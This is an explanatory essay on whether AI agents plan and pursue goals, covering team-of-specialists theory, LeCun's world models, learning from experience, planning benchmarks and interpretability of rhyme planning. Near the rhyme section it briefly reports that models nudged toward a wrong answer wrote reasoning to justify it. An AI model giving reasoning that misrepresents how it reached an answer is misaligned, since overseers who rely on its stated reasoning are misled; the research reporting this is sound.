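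A team also needs a router to send each input to the right specialist. The router adds error equal to the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the harm that choice does. For a neural-network router, Liao and colleagues estimate the chance as proportional to √(*K*/*M*), where *M* is the number of examples used to train the router. They estimate the harm as proportional to 1 − 1/√*K*, assuming the tasks have almost nothing in common. That assumption cannot strictly hold in the example, because ten separate four-dimensional tasks would need at least 40 dimensions. With 10 specialists and the constants again set to 1, a router trained on 10,000 examples adds about 0.02 to the error. A router trained on only 100 examples adds 0.22, which would cancel nearly all of the specialists' advantage at 10⁸ training examples.

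Real teams do more than choose one specialist, so Liao and colleagues extend the result to graphs where agents pass their outputs forward and nothing loops back. In a chain of five agents, the first agent's mistake grows 16 times if every later step doubles the errors it receives, and shrinks to a sixteenth if every step halves them. Adding up how strongly each agent's error affects the final result gives a factor *C*(*G*), which is 31 for the doubling chain and about 1.9 for the halving chain. The team's error is then about *C*(*G*)(*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*). This gives designers a sensible reason to put checking or voting after long chains and before critical decisions.

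Liao and colleagues conclude that a team's error falls "exponentially faster" than a single model's as long as *C*(*G*) is finite. This condition excludes very few designs, since any finite graph with finite sensitivities meets it. The size of the factor still matters, because when *d* is 4, a team organised like the first chain needs about 65,000 times as much data to match one organised like the second.

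### Do the assumptions hold?

The specialists' advantage grows with data as a power law, not "exponentially". In the example, their error divided by the single model's is proportional to *N*^(−0.2), so a hundred times more data makes the ratio only about 2.5 times smaller. The advantage does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the gap between a billion and 10²⁰ examples shows.

Liao and colleagues also use a faster rate than the one in the classical result they cite, which gives an error of at least about *N*^(−1/(2+*D*)) when the data are noisy. If the classical rate is used for both the single model and the specialists, the specialists do not catch up until about 4 billion examples. However, adding up the errors of all ten specialists exaggerates the team's error, because each input goes to only one of them, and an average would be fairer. With both corrections, the specialists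 still do better at a million examples, with an error of about 0.15 compared with 0.53 for the single model.

The serious problem is that the proof gives the specialists information that the single model lacks. Each specialist receives a map from the *D* original coordinates to the *d* that matter, while the single model has to learn as if its data filled the whole space. Real networks can discover such structure on their own. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) proves that deep networks can learn at a rate that depends on the dimension of the surface the data lie on, not on the number of coordinates. Later work extends such results to transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) used the same idea to explain how quickly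 a single network's loss falls as the network grows, and tested the explanation on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

Liao and colleagues reply that the space needed to hold all the tasks grows as tasks are added. It does, but the surfaces within it keep the same dimension, just as a network of ten mountain roads is still one-dimensional. A single model that found the ten surfaces would have an error of roughly (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*), about the same as the specialists' average, so the specialists' advantage in the table would disappear. Liao and colleagues use the smaller dimension themselves when they describe how a transformer's error on a task depends on its number of parameters, and switch to *D* only when they compare a single model with a team.

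That leaves the average trap, which arises only when tasks have conflicting best settings. These settings had to conflict in the example with one adjustable number, but a large network can recognise the task and use different parts of itself for each one. Liao and colleagues assume that each task has a single best setting nearby and that any move away from it increases the loss. Large networks usually have many equally good settings, so one of them may suit several tasks. In the next step of the proof, they assume that the model is large enough to fit all its training data perfectly, but such a model doesn't have to compromise on those data.

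Tasks do interfere with each other in practice, and Liao and colleagues are right that researchers have spent years trying to reduce this. But tasks can also help each other. Earlier training on other tasks helped Gato learn some new ones, though it made Gato worse at *Boxing*. A general proof that specialists perform better would have to account for both effects.

Liao and colleagues also consider tasks that partly overlap. They conclude that the team's advantage shrinks smoothly as the overlap grows and disappears only when the overlap is complete. Their own formula does not support this for every level of accuracy. With the numbers in the example and a target error of 0.1, the team needs more data than the single model once the overlap exceeds 75 percent. Language tasks share much, including grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge, so a large overlap is quite plausible.

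They also claim that there is a best number of specialists, since too few would not be specialised enough and too many would make routing hard. They label one part of their formula, *KC*/*N*^(1/*d*), where *C* is a constant, as falling with *K*, but it rises. The routing cost rises too, so a single specialist is best under the formula as written. The claim works only if dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler, which would lower *d*. That may well be true of some tasks, but Liao and colleagues give no rule for how fast *d* falls.

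The theorem doesn't apply to many real teams, because they consist of one model under several sets of instructions. It assumes that each specialist has its own parameters and learns its own task from its own share of the data. The copies that Evans and colleagues imagine an agent making of itself would have the same weights as the original, and therefore the same average trap. Even specialists with different weights often begin as copies of a large general model. Liao and colleagues' evidence that specialists need less data comes from a study of LoRA, a method for efficiently adapting large pre-trained models, so those specialists depend on the single-model training that the proof is used to argue against. A team of copies might still benefit from working in parallel, from separate context windows or from checking one another's work, but the theorem doesn't predict the size of these benefits,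 so they have to be measured.

### Mixture-of-experts and failing teams

One objection that Liao and colleagues answer is that a mixture-of-experts model already does what they recommend. In such a model, a learned router sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and developers train the router and experts together. Liao and colleagues agree that this fits the routing part of their theory, and they see the success of these models as support for it. But they argue that agent teams go further, because agents have independent parameters and can reason over many steps, use tools, and pass work through more complicated graphs.

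A single agent can also have most of those extra abilities. Codex, for example, is a language-model agent that reasons over many steps and uses tools. If a mixture-of-experts model gets the benefits of routing, the routing theorem supports dividing up a network internally but does not show that the parts have to be separate agents. Only the graphs remain as a possible advantage of teams, and the result for graphs relies on the same comparison with a single model that cannot find the structure in its data.

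The other objection is that teams of agents often fail. Liao and colleagues accept this, and cite research that attributes the failures to poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking. They argue that the agents are badly connected, so errors grow as they pass from one agent to the next. They regard most current frameworks as fixed pipelines "masquerading as true Agentic AI", and point to better results from a well-designed team of agents at Anthropic.

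Bad connections are a plausible cause of failure, and La Malfa and colleagues found a similar weakness in today's teams. But if every failure is blamed on bad design, no result could count against the theory. Liao and colleagues could avoid this by estimating *C*(*G*) for several teams in advance and predicting which would beat a single model with the same data and computing power. They give the formula for such a test but no measurements, and they describe tracing failures to particular parts of a graph as an open problem.

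## Views that place the decisive step elsewhere

Some researchers don't think that agents built from language models, whether working alone or in teams, are the decisive step. One view is that the decisive step was the single large model inside the agent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an agent can't really plan until it has learned how the physical world works. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks an agent must keep learning from its own experience. Each view implies that today's agents will fail at certain things, so results from 2026 can support or weaken it.

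### A single large model is enough

Reed and colleagues built Gato expecting one network to handle more tasks as it grew. In a 2023 *Noema* essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time were already general intelligences, though flawed, because one model could handle a wide range of subjects and follow instructions for new tasks. Agüera y Arcas has since also argued for the social route, which is consistent with the essay if a single model already contains something like a society.

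The history of the field gives this view some support. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls that in 2017 most people hoped to reach general intelligence by training agents from scratch on harder and harder tasks. That approach produced agents that were superhuman at particular games but had no general ability. Broader abilities came from training large models on huge datasets, and developers then went back to building agents on top of those models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that explores 3D worlds, both draw their abilities from a pretrained model.

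Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said much the same in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei still holds a hypothesis from 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, lists the seven things that matter under this hypothesis, none of which is a harness or a way of arranging agents. They are computing power, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical matters of normalization and conditioning.

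On this view, an agent will fail wherever its model fails, and a better harness will help only a little. The prediction is hard to check against the year's successes because models and harnesses improved together, so any success can be credited to the model. The view would be hard to defend if the same model, with no further training, gained a whole new range of abilities from a different harness or from working in a team.

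### LeCun's six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that people learn quickly because they have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next. He uses this to explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need millions of trials and still do worse. A learner who already understands roughly how heavy objects move doesn't have to skid off the road to find out that the car was going too fast.

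The proposed agent has six modules. Suppose it is a robot that has to fetch a cup from behind a kettle. The perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state, *s*[0]. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for example by making perception concentrate on the cup and the kettle. The world model predicts the state that would follow from a possible action:

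*s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).

The cost module reduces any state, real or imagined, to a single number that measures how undesirable it is. Designers fix one part of this number in advance, the intrinsic cost, which covers things such as damage and wasted energy. The other part comes from a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs from examples in the short-term memory. The last module, the actor, proposes actions and sends the chosen one to the motors.

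The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-1, the actor goes straight from the current state to an action, like a driver braking at a red light. In Mode-2, it plans. The actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up the cost of those states:

*F* = Σₜ *C*(*s*[*t*]).

The actor then repeatedly changes the sequence to reduce *F* until it finds a plan for which *F* is low. It carries out only the first action or two before observing the world again and making a new plan.

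The actor doesn't have to guess which alterations will help. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. Take a made-up case in which the gripper is 6 cm from the cup and has two moves, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The cost is the square of the distance left at the end, plus the square of each move to represent energy:

(6 − *a*₀ − *a*₁)² + *a*₀² + *a*₁².

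Staying still has a cost of 36, while two moves of 3 cm reach the cup at a cost of 18. Slightly shorter moves would save more in energy than they would add in distance, so the actor shortens both to 2 cm, which lowers the cost to 12. The robot makes the first move and plans again from 4 cm away. If its moves are too small to reach the cup, the configurator can give energy less weight.

LeCun doesn't present planning with a world model as new, and writes that other people had already formulated almost all the ideas in the proposal. Engineers call this kind of planning model-predictive control, and they have used models that predict the effect of an action since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in learning both the world model and the cost. The world model serves the same purpose as the operators in STRIPS, but the effects of each action are learned rather than written by hand. MuZero also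 planned with a learned model, but it needed a separate one for each game, whereas LeCun wants one configurable world model that learns mostly from observation.

### Predicting without the pixels

A world model trained to predict every detail of a video would mostly be predicting details that don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder summarizes a piece of video as a list of numbers, another summarizes the next piece, and a predictor learns to predict the second summary from the first. The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But if they left out everything, prediction would be trivially easy, so training has to reward summaries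 that keep as much information as possible.

JEPAs can also be stacked, so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. For a cook making crêpes, the top level covers mixing the batter, frying it and flipping the crêpe, while the lowest covers hand movements from one millisecond to the next. Each step of the high-level plan becomes a goal for the level below. Hierarchical task planning is arranged the same way, but here the agent would learn how to break up the task instead of relying on methods from a programmer.

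Planning in Mode-2 is slow, and LeCun expects the agent to use it to train Mode-1. Once the robot has planned its movements around many kettles, the actor can learn to produce similar movements without planning. Language models went through a similar change when reinforcement learning moved planning from the harness into their weights, though they had no separate world model to plan with. *LeWAM* (2026) combines LeCun's two modes in one network, which can act directly or use its predictions to compare possible actions.

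### World models on real robots

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested this kind of planning at Meta. They kept an existing video encoder fixed and trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. For each task, somebody gave the robot one photograph of the desired result. The planner looked for the actions that would minimize

‖*ẑ*ₜ₊ₕ − *z*g‖₁,

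the difference between the encoder's summary of the photograph, *z*g, and the predicted summary *h* steps ahead. It did this by sampling many sequences of actions and concentrating the search around the best ones.

Zholus and colleagues also tried two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm, in percent.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
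|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π₀-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The models were trained differently and received their goals in different forms, so the comparison isn't fair. π₀.₅ did best on the hardest task but never lifted an object, perhaps because its robot training data rarely used the word "lift". A planner that works from a photograph doesn't have this problem, because its goal isn't given in words.

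As Zholus and colleagues used more computing power for training, their simulated robot gained skills in a sensible order. It first learned to reach a position, then to move while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object. Larger models were reliably better when trained to predict ten steps ahead, but when trained to predict only two, a model with 300 million parameters did better at the obstacle task than one with a billion.

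These experiments tested only part of LeCun's design. A person chose the goal, the system had no critic or hierarchy of subgoals, and the world model predicted one future instead of several. A multi-step plan also took several seconds, which is too slow for real-time use. Predicting summaries still takes much less computation than generating pixels. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, reports about 16 seconds per action for an earlier JEPA, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

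Some people who believe in world models still want them to generate pixels. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, takes a scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what might happen next, so that people can check its predictions against real events. In WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the university's president, Eric Xing, compares learning about the world from text alone to learning to swim from theory.

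### LeCun's predictions in 2026

LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he repeated that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

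One of LeCun's more specific claims has failed. In an interview quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he described a language model as a system that has enormous memory and powers of retrieval but does not invent new solutions. In November 2026, as *AI #196* recounts, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, so there was no existing proof to retrieve.

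In Seoul that October, LeCun accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, but attributed this to the predictable sequences these subjects involve, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. LeCun argued that the physical world is much less predictable, and that there are still no fully self-driving cars and no robots that can do a task without any training. This narrower prediction has held up better. But robots with world models don't yet handle physical tasks reliably either. After training on thousands of hours of robot video, the largest RoboJEPA failed at nearly three-quarters of its pick-and-place attempts.

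It is also unclear how much this matters for an agent that works through text. The Lisbon agent has to foresee that a traveller without a coach seat will be stuck in Porto, which takes some kind of model of the world but not a simulation of moving objects. A theorem about capable agents implies that a language model may have learned such a model without anyone designing it. RoboJEPA's planner needs an image of its goal, so it could not be given the goal of arriving by 9 a.m. for under 400 euros. LeCun's full design could express that goal as a cost function, but the modules needed to do so are among its least developed parts.

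### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton object instead to AI systems' dependence on human data. According to VentureBeat's summary, their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that AI systems will come to rely less on data from people and will improve by interacting with the world. A system that imitates people can reproduce much of what they know but has trouble going beyond it. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over long periods from rewards based on the consequences of their actions, not on a person's opinion of those actions. A health agent, for instance, might learn over months from its user's sleep and heart rate.

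Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through trial and error in a proof-checking program. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) also connects their proposal to this project.

Sutton later proposed an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An option is a learned way of behaving, with a rule for when to stop. The agent notices a feature of its situation, such as having a cup in its hand, and sets itself the task of bringing that about. It learns an option that does so, learns to predict the option's results, and uses those predictions to plan. New options let it notice new features, and the process continues for as long as the agent runs. The agent keeps writing its own plan library and, like LeCun's, plans with a learned model. But OaK depends on neural networks that can keep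 learning without losing what they already know, and Sutton acknowledges that researchers don't yet have a reliable method for this.

On this view, language-model agents will struggle to go beyond human knowledge and to learn on the job. The mathematics of 2026 went well beyond human knowledge, but it isn't straightforward evidence against Silver and Sutton, because proofs are easy to check and a model can therefore learn from its own attempts at them, much as AlphaProof did.

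Reinforcement learning on long tasks already fits much of their description, since an agent trained on simulated journeys to Lisbon learns from how those journeys turn out. However, its developers choose the journeys and the reward, and the agent stops learning when travellers start to use it.

### What an agent keeps after deployment

A deployed agent can still save written notes and skills, and its developer may use records of its work to train the next model. But the current model's weights don't change, so the agent keeps only what it or someone else has saved to a file.

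That leaves out a lot of what people learn at work. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that a company could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody wants to build a new training process for each small part of a job. The ability to learn such skills on the job is called continual learning.

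At the time, Patel took the companies' spending as evidence that their models could not learn on the job. The companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn these things as they worked. Patel also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who said that spending billions on having experts write questions and example answers resembled the era of expert systems. So the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck has not entirely gone away, although experts now supply examples instead of rules.

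According to the commentary on the February 2026 interview, however, Amodei places learning from the text in the context window somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and thinks the difference from human learners probably won't matter. This is plausible for facts and preferences, which fit into text, but less so for the macrophages, because the biologist may not be able to put into words what she is looking for. World models alone do not solve the problem either, since RoboJEPA's weights were also fixed by the time it controlled a robot.

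### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. Some people had replied that automated AI researchers would solve the problem sooner. Patel found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability.

Eleven months later, Patel had moved close to that position. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluation organization METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. This estimate is rough. *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes a forecaster's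 summary saying that METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

The other reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions, but thinks AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable, and it can measure both.

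In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that today's agents lack the basic abilities needed to learn on the job, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, Patel now thinks that systems with this weakness might do the research that removes it.

The evidence that AI-accelerated research will produce a method for continual learning is indirect. Faster work on well-defined tasks shows that AI is useful to researchers, but not that it is getting closer to such a method. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering and experiments to become much easier, but doubts that this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate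 what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that such an acceleration would lead AI to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel suggests a measure that would bear directly on the question: how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. People are still much better at this. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, during 2027, but an agent could do that after long training on each game, whereas one capable of continual learning would need little practice.

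## Whether today's agents really plan and pursue goals

An agent plans when it chooses actions based on what it predicts they will lead to. The Lisbon agent plans if it foresees that the traveller could be stranded in Porto and so checks for a coach seat before paying for the flight there. Behaviour is goal-directed if it adapts to new circumstances in order to reach the same goal, as when the agent reroutes the traveller through Porto after Lisbon airport closes.

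An agent can pursue a goal without planning, or the reverse. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees when somebody opens a window, but it predicts nothing. A program that works out a route in advance and sticks to it when the road is closed has planned, but its behaviour is not goal-directed. An agent that repeats a familiar sequence of steps may do neither. "Search, book, confirm" suits most trips, and a model trained on thousands of travel stories can write it down without predicting the effect of any step. Such an agent behaves differently from one that plans or pursues goals only when the familiar sequence stops working, so the most informative tests change something that the sequence depends on.

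### Blocksworld and its disguised version

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, uses an old planning puzzle called Blocksworld. The prompt, which *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reproduces, lists four actions: pick up a block, unstack one block from another, put a block down, and stack one block on another. The agent can hold only one block at a time.

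*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a small problem of this kind. Block 3 is on block 1, block 1 is on block 4, and block 2 is on the table by itself. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Block 3 is already in place, but block 4 is at the bottom of the pile, so the agent has to take block 3 off block 1, take block 1 off block 4, put block 3 back on block 1, and put block 2 on block 4. Each move takes two actions, so the shortest plan has eight. The first move undoes the part of the goal that was already achieved, so an agent that never did this could not start the plan.

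A model might still solve such a problem from memory, because its training text may include Blocksworld problems with their solutions. To guard against this, Kambhampati's group made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) explains that this version replaces the usual names with nonsensical ones. For example, "unstack" might become "zorp", with rules that state when an agent may zorp something and what changes afterwards. The same eight actions still solve the problem. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner like STRIPS, which uses only the preconditions and effects of each action.

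Early language models did badly even when the problems weren't disguised. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, the open model BLOOM, and a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. All three performed poorly on problems with at most five blocks, most of which needed no more than eight actions. GPT-4 later fell short on most of PlanBench's Blocksworld tests.

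Kambhampati concluded that language models cannot plan, although they can help a system that has other ways of checking plans. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts part of Kambhampati's argument, which is that a language model takes the same time to produce every token, however hard the problem is, and so cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own. This is a good objection to a model that has to answer at once, but a reasoning model can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more before it answers.

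In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 family. On Mystery Blocksworld, where earlier models had always done badly, o1 solved 247 of 600 problems, or about 41 percent, and 224 of 600 in a version with randomized names. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took more than a minute.

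### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems, generating 45 new ones in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. One domain was Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Others involved running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 360, first with ordinary names and then with random strings instead.

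| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans for unfamiliar problems. They also fit the reply to Kambhampati's argument about time, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit.

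Even when problems were disguised with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from the problems' structure, though it never recognised the other four. It may have drawn on what it had read about the domains it recognised, but this can't explain much of its success, because it did about as well in the others. With random names, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

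A model can produce a valid plan by following a fixed recipe, without looking ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. This works for any Blocksworld problem, so the model doesn't have to compare the later effects of different moves, although it does have to keep track of hundreds of blocks. Sokoban is a better test of foresight because the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make it impossible to get every box onto a target square. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's biggest leads over the planners were in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as making sandwiches.

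The classical planners also had far fewer computing resources. Each ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

Smaller models can still fail completely. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests planning with open-weight models run on researchers' own computers, and a language model planning directly solved none of its disguised Blocksworld problems. The paper's system, which combines Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning, solved 74 percent of the Mystery problems and 79 percent of those with randomized names.

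### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can't tell from a correct plan how the model found it, so some look for planning inside the network. They often study rhyming verse, because a poet who thinks of the rhyming word early can write a line that leads up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a word that rhymed.

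They then altered these features to see whether the model was using them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about a powerful habit instead. The middle of the line changed too, losing its comparison with a starving animal. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The model had therefore chosen earlier words to suit a later one, which is planning on a very small scale.

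Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools gave a satisfying account of what the model was doing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their examples show that a mechanism exists, not how common it is.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test because one can often predict a model's later words from its internal activity even if it isn't planning, as with a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. To count as planning, a model must have an internal representation that causes it to write the later word and to prepare the preceding text for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features for "accountant" were active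 before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Smaller versions often wrote "a".

The same models did less well with couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme generally made it no easier to reach than the original words did, so the models seldom adjusted the rest of the line to fit the rhyme they had stored.

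Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reached a more favourable conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, changing their activity near the end of the first line altered both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. Given only the second line without its final word, the models still chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had led up to it.

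However, changing the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because that word determines the next line's rhyme. A model that didn't plan ahead and used the word only when it needed a rhyme would also respond to the change. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break separately. In the largest models of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when they replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes often, up to 63 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded and continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

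So only some models plan their rhymes, and their plans cover only about eight words. An agent's plan for a long task is mostly in its written reasoning, which is easier to study but not always an accurate record. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and the model wrote reasoning to justify it. In those cases, the model seems to have settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

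### Planning inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of a learned planning mechanism comes from networks that don't use language. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a type of network that dates from 2019, before language-model agents. Their network had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the puzzle or a search procedure. By contrast, MuZero's designers programmed its search, although it learned its model of a game.

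The Sokoban network had nonetheless developed an internal plan that influenced its moves and predicted them about 50 steps ahead. The plan grew longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it made a push it couldn't undo. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training had encouraged this circling. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

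*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the network stores its plan. Many of its channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the puzzle, represent how likely the network is to move in a given direction, either soon or later. Extra time helps the network improve the plan. When researchers showed it the opening position ten times before letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7 percent. Like MuZero, though, it can plan only within the game it was trained on.

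### Richens and colleagues' theorem

LeCun holds that an agent needs a world model to plan. Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can do without one because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently general agent cannot do without a world model.

The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to observe the current state and reach any state from any other. The probabilities of an action's results must not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and always choose the same one given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, where *n* is greater than 1. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

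Let *P* be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can calculate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For example, if *P* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 when *n* is 11 and 0.06 when *n* is 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore have more accurate information about its world.

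In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons before trying a sticky door ten times. The left button wins if the door opens at most *k* times, and the right button wins if it opens more often. If the robot presses right when *k* is 7 and left when *k* is 8, it is acting as if the door opens about eight times in ten. A policy that chooses well for every *k* must contain this information, however the robot acquired it.

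Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can be perfect at every immediate goal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. When they tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

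*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. Agents that choose partly at random must have a *δ* below one half, and the model recovered from them is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds for agents that succeed at far fewer goals than the original version required.

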